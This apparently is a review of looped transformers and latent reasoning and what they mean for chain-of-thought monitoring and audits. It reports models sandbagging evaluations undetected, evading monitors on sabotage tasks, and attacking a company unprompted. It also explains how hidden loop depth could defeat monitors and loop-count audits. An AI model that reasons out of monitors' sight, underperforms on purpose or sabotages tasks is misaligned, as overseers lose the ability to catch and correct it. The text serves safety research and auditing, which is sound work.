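The most convincing demonstration is on parity. Kaissis and colleagues trained a one-layer block to run one loop per bit on inputs of up to 21 bits, and it was still perfectly accurate on 40-bit inputs. On the input 0101…, the influence scores rose and fell every four loops, so the researchers examined the hidden state at the answer position and found that it cycled through four clusters. They then replaced the output layer with a table that assigns a parity to each cluster. The table gave the correct parity for every held-out alternating input and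 for about 93% of the ordinary 40-bit test inputs.

We would expect four clusters from a model that handles one bit per loop. The running parity of 0101… is 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats, so the pair of current bit and parity so far cycles through four values. One bit per loop also matches the speed of about one position per loop that Zhang and colleagues measured in parity models with large budgets. The four-cluster result is probably the closest that work on trained loops has come to the induction circuit's combination of a simple rule and a working substitute for part of the network, though the clusters come from a single, very regular input.

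The method's results on larger tasks are harder to interpret. On Sudoku, training examples had influence over more loops when the test puzzle was harder. But the claim that hard training puzzles have their influence in later loops rests on a small difference. For hard test puzzles, loops 17 to 32 accounted for 25.3% of the influence of hard training puzzles and 24.3% of the influence of easy ones.

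In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, the last loop usually accounted for at least half of the influence of training examples on school mathematics problems, whether the model ran two loops or 16. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its loops, since it seems to detect which ones are last. A loop that shrinks small differences would produce the same pattern without a counter. If each loop halves the effect of a change in the state, the loops have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, counting back from the last. The last loop then has two-thirds of the total weight with two loops and just over half with 16. Kaissis and colleagues leave the question to later work. They also caution that the influence scores measure the similarity of gradients and don't establish what removing an example from training would do.

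### What Ouro can report about its own state

If models could describe their own intermediate states, researchers would have less to decode. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) tested whether looping helps them do so, using both sizes of Ouro and the reasoning version of each, with one to eight loops. In the first experiment, the models judged whether a response was safe or whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Linear probes, trained on 16,000 examples for each task, made the same judgements from the hidden state at a layer 80% of the way through the block.

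In ordinary language models, such probes are often more accurate than the model's own verbal judgement. With more loops, this gap narrowed in Ouro, partly because its verbal judgements improved overall and partly because the probes slowly became less accurate. Chen and colleagues interpret the probes' decline as a loss of information in the hidden state. The information could also have moved to another layer or stopped being linearly separable, and a linear probe at one layer would miss it in either case. Ouro was also trained with four loops, so half of the range tested is beyond the number used in training.

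The second experiment planted a concept in the hidden state. For each of 50 concepts, Chen and colleagues took the difference between its hidden state and an average over 100 others, added this vector during one loop, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what it was about. They ran 64 trials per concept and subtracted false alarms from the detection score. The models detected the injection more often when it came close to the last loop, but they named the concept better only when the injection came in the last loop.

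Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's access to its own states doesn't extend past the final loop. A simpler possibility is that a vector added late in the last loop, with only a few layers left to pass through, pushes the model directly towards the concept's name without the model needing to detect it. A vector added in an earlier loop goes through the entire block again, which can transform or erase it. The concept may also affect the answer even when the model fails to name it. Still, the experiment shows that a loop's intermediate contents don't become easier to report just because later loops process them again.

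### Hidden reasoning without loops

Some of the most encouraging evidence about hidden reasoning comes from models that don't loop their layers. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, which feed hidden states back as extra "latent" tokens instead of writing out reasoning steps. They trained versions of both from GPT-2 Small and from a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using six latent tokens per question.

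Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the latent tokens. On two tests of logical reasoning, the models nearly always gave the same answer without them. When they trained models on identical data to answer either immediately or after latent reasoning, the two modes' scores on these tests differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Searching those tokens for reasoning steps could have produced an elaborate explanation of something the models didn't use.

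On arithmetic word problems, the latent tokens did matter. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the output layer to each latent token, kept the ten highest-scoring words or numbers, and searched them for a complete correct solution in the right order, such as 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and then 30 + 40 = 70. When steps could also use numbers from the question as inputs, they found a solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. They found solutions to unrelated problems in only 2% to 8% of cases, so most of the matches were not due to chance. When the inputs also had to come from the latent tokens, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, which store intermediate results but few of the inputs.

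A second method needs no known solution. It proposes a step, changes one of the step's inputs in the question three times, and checks whether the decoded result changes accordingly. In the best model, 93% of correct answers had a full chain in which every step passed at least one of the three checks, and 67% had a chain in which every step passed all three. Wrong answers had such chains much less often. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that neither method proves the model uses the steps the method found.

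So a model can reason without words and remain fairly legible, at least when read with a tool as simple as the output layer. But Coconut and CODI learned from correct written solutions, which encourages their hidden states to follow the same steps. Huginn learned from ordinary text, and a similar search for intermediate results in it found little. The chain-following loops formed a staircase without supervised steps, though their task had exactly one correct result per hop. A model's training objective and the kind of task it learns may affect its legibility more than whether it loops.

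*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger causal claim about Coconut-style latent tokens. It reports that early tokens are critical and that editing them can steer the answer. The results support the second claim better than the first. Removing every latent token changed only 10.7% of answers. Small edits to an early token changed 21.5% or 24.1%, but the researchers chose those edits to point towards the correct answer. Such an edit can work by pushing the model in a direction it rarely takes by itself, so it shows that the state is controllable but provides little evidence about the state's normal role.

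Patching from another prompt is a stricter test, because the model itself produced the replacement state and the donor prompt's answer is known beforehand. In the best runs of the chain-following loops, such patches switched nearly all answers to the donor's. Chang and colleagues found that transplanting a whole sequence of latent tokens from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%.

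## What loops mean for human oversight of AI reasoning

Probes and patching are still mainly research tools. AI companies also use a simpler method to oversee deployed models. They train reasoning models to write out a chain of thought before answering, and a monitor (usually another language model) scans this text for signs of trouble. If a looped model does some of its reasoning in its hidden state instead, the monitor has less to read.

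### What written reasoning shows an overseer

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, without grading the steps in between. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that the steps can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to leave out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. When a model exploits a flaw in a test or sabotages a task, its written reasoning often shows this, and a monitor can then block the action or refer it to a person. The text can also help researchers notice that a model has recognised that it is being tested and may be behaving differently as a result.

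Written reasoning is also useful after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

A model might stop writing down what it intends to do, so Korbak and colleagues put more weight on a second argument, that hard tasks require it to write out its reasoning. In an untied transformer, information moves up from lower layers to higher ones, and attention carries it from earlier positions to later ones. A result from a high layer can return to a low one only if the model writes a token, which then enters the first layer as new input. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass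 through the text.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates this with a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers has to write down intermediate results, where a monitor can catch them. A model that can loop those layers ten times before writing anything could finish the plan unseen.

Even without loops, this argument has gaps. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part internally, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning at all. A model could also give words private meanings, although training on human text makes this less likely.

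*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer). Loops mainly threaten coverage. A looped model can write clear and truthful sentences but leave out steps it completed internally, and a monitor that only checks whether the text makes sense would miss the omission.

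### Loops in place of written steps

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proved that loops can replace written steps in principle. If a transformer writes $T$ steps before it answers, some looped transformer can reach the same result in $T$ loops without writing any steps. The proof builds on the observation that written reasoning is already a kind of loop, since the model runs all its layers, adds one token to the text, and runs the same layers again on the longer text.

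The looped model does the same thing internally, using blank positions after the prompt as a scratchpad. In each loop, the block computes what the original model would write next and stores it in the next blank position, while a mask keeps every other position unchanged. For (9 + 8) × 2, the first loop might store 17 and the second might store 34 in the position after it. After $T$ loops, the scratchpad contains everything the original model would have written.

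Like the hand-built models that perform gradient descent, this construction shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. It also saves little computation, because each loop redoes the work of a full pass through the original model. An overseer who knew about the scratchpad could read the hidden steps, since the construction stores each one as a token. But a trained model need not use such a readable format. It could also do more per loop than the construction does, because a loop can update every position at once, whereas written reasoning adds one token at a time.

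Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate sums. With 32 numbers, a single layer looped 12 times was right 99.6% of the time, while a single layer used once was never right. They also trained language models on ordinary text. A model with 12 layers looped twice scored higher than a model with 24 distinct layers on mathematical word problems (34.3% vs. 29.3%), but lower on questions that require recalling facts (9.3% vs. 11.2%).

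Accuracy in these language models rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so each doubling of depth added about the same number of percentage points. But the researchers trained a separate model for each number of loops. The trend therefore doesn't predict what happens when someone raises the loop count of a model that has already been trained.

In released looped language models, loops are still far from replacing written reasoning. Extra loops hardly helped Huginn on school mathematics problems unless it also wrote out its steps.

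### Hidden steps in ordinary transformers

Ordinary transformers also compute a great deal between one written token and the next. For oversight, the important questions are how many dependent steps a model can take unseen and what it can do with them. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind count these steps using opaque serial depth, which they define as the length of the longest computation a model can do that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a written token.

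Depth counts only operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because pairs can be added in parallel, reducing eight numbers to four, then two, then one. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has a calculated depth of at most 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are counts of elementary operations, such as multiplications, so they are much larger than the number of reasoning steps a model could take. The actual depths may also be lower, since there may be a shallower way to compute the same result.

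Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies a similar measure to looped models by multiplying the depth of one loop by the number of loops. By this measure, 60 layers that run twice are as deep as 120 layers that run once. Redwood reports that no open model with written reasoning has a depth above 17,000, and that doubling a model's depth by looping would equal years of growth at the usual pace.

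Models of equal depth can still differ in how well they reason without writing out their steps. On simple reasoning tasks such as tracing variable assignments, Saunshi's 12-layer model looped twice scored 51.2%, compared with 47.5% for the untied 24-layer model. Looped models also learned to combine stored facts in ways that an equally deep untied model never did. On tasks that repeat the same kind of step, judging a looped model by its depth alone may therefore underestimate what it can do.

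The number of loops per token can also be misleading. Huginn has an optional memory-saving mode in which early loops at one position can attend to the results of late loops at previous positions. A hidden result can then pass from token to token and gain depth each time, even if no token gets more than ten loops. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe similar growth in recurrent networks that pass a hidden state along the text. The opaque depth of these networks increases in proportion to the text's length.

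### The dispute over looped models

Korbak and colleagues say Huginn's design could weaken oversight because such models might not need to write out any of their reasoning. They recommend that developers consider whether to use such an architecture and explain their decision when they release the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures altogether.

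*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines how developers could argue formally that a model is safe because people can read its reasoning. For that argument to work, either models must continue to reason in readable text, or developers must train another model to translate the hidden reasoning. Developers would also have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe through what it computes in a single pass. Looping makes this harder to show because it can make a single pass much longer.

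Developers of looped models emphasise performance. Geiping and colleagues point out that their approach needs no specially written training examples and works with short contexts. In their survey of latent reasoning, Zhu and colleagues argue that language is a bottleneck because a written token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers can carry 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. These figures describe capacity, and a model may use only a small part of it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read the intermediate states.

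Another motive for using loops is to save computation. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, but doesn't name them. The matched comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggests a much smaller saving, at least in training. Kahn adds that hiding part of the reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. Ouro's developers also claim that its reasoning is more faithful, but they didn't run a causal test.

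Some researchers expect interpretability tools to recover at least part of the reasoning that no longer appears in the text. A few who have worked with Huginn think loops could make models easier to interpret, since training with random loop counts requires the model to produce a usable prediction after every loop. But such a prediction gives only a single token at each position, whereas a chain of thought explains a step in sentences. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the most serious safety failures, and Korbak and colleagues think practical tools for overseeing AI agents will require further breakthroughs.

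### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Kahn writes that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astral Codex Ten quotes Pachocki as writing that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

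Kahn's account of this reply implies that Astra uses some looping, but he quotes Pachocki only on "architecture changes", and Pachocki promised details later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra doesn't mention looping. On 9 September, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still described the architecture as rumour. No frontier developer appears to have published a description of a deployed looped model.

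The evidence about other companies is weaker still. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news article, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique, citing TechCrunch, which cited The Information. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that either company has deployed the technique.

If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra's hidden depth is not far outside the range of earlier models. Astral Codex Ten explains the reasoning with a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. Each token then passes through eight layers, which should be no worse for oversight than building an eight-layer model. But it is unclear whether Pachocki's statement covers one token or a whole response, which matters if hidden results can pass between tokens. A developer may also be able to add loops later without building a new model.

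Much of the criticism is about the precedent. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard on readable reasoning.

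OpenAI's tests show that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. They found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

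The overview also describes Astra as better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But if those flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, a less revealing chain of thought would also lower the count.

OpenAI still monitors the chains of thought of Astra and similar models in internal use, and calls preserving its ability to do so a core goal of its research. But it also says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

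The cause of the decline is disputed. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. If Astra's loop count is adjustable, OpenAI could help settle the question by measuring the same model's monitorability at several loop counts.

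### An audit at 8 loops and a model at 32

A company might run a looped model at 32 loops after auditors tested it at eight. In a model with Huginn's layout, this would raise the effective depth from 36 to 132 layers without changing any weights. With hidden vectors of length 4,096 and a context of 32,768 tokens, Redwood's formula for standard transformers gives an opaque depth of about 2,900 in the audit and 10,600 in use.

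The auditors might have tested the model at eight loops by giving it longer and longer plans to carry out without writing anything down. If it completes one step per loop, as some small models did on lists of shuffles, it would fail on every plan with more than eight steps. The auditors might then conclude that the model must write out its work on longer plans. But at 32 loops, it could finish a 20-step plan before writing its first word.

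Testing only at 32 loops wouldn't be enough either if the company also allows lower settings. Some models become less accurate when they run too many loops, so one that is at its best with 16 could be most capable of hidden reasoning at a setting the auditors skipped. An audit should therefore cover the whole permitted range and record more than the loop count:

| What to record | Why it matters |
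|---|---|
| The loop counts used in training | Behaviour outside this range is harder to predict |
| The stopping rule, its threshold and the maximum number of loops | A user or developer may be able to change how long the model runs |
| The spread of loop counts on real prompts | Real prompts may get more loops than the auditors' prompts |
| Which loops at earlier positions each loop can attend to | Hidden depth may grow with the length of the text |
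| Scores with and without written reasoning, at each loop count | The difference shows how much the model depends on text |
| Hidden states from the first loop on, at every position | Late loops look alike once the state settles, and some steps may happen away from the answer position |

Auditors also need causal tests. A probe might detect from the state after the sixth loop whether the model has recognised that it is being tested, but this doesn't show that the recognition changes the model's behaviour. Auditors could predict how the behaviour should change without the recognition, then replace the part of the state that the probe reads with the corresponding part from a run in which the model hadn't recognised a test. Random replacements of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

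Outside auditors can't learn most of these details from the model's answers. Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly report externally verified information about how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning. A company can calculate opaque depth before training begins. But the measure ignores changes in training that make the written text less informative, so companies would need to test monitorability as well.

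In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online debate about hidden reasoning, one participant argues against relying on such tests alone, because they would make models look safer than they are. The participant suggests that companies make commitments about both monitorability and architecture.

### Whether small models are a reliable guide

Much of the evidence behind these recommendations comes from small models trained on chains of links, shuffles or regression, and it may not apply to large language models. For example, researchers who looked for intermediate results in Huginn found few. A company could reasonably object that its model doesn't take one step per loop, and that an auditor therefore has no basis for worrying about a hidden 20-step plan.

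The objection is right about the pace. We shouldn't estimate what a large model can do in 32 loops from a small model's speed on shuffles. But the case for testing models at the loop counts used in practice doesn't depend on that speed. Ouro's accuracy on olympiad problems fell by about half between four loops and eight, so in language models too, results at one loop count can fail to hold at another. The warning about late loops also applies to models of any size whose state settles, as Huginn's does.

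Weak results from current looped language models offer only limited reassurance. Ouro made little use of its loops on short programs until Jin and colleagues added their small correction. An audit of the original model would not have shown how little training it needed to make better use of them.

Tests on small models can't establish how much reasoning a large looped model can do without writing it out. Korbak and colleagues call for direct tests of how well models reason without written steps, including on tasks where they act as agents. Auditors would have to repeat these tests on a looped model at several loop counts, and again after any further training.
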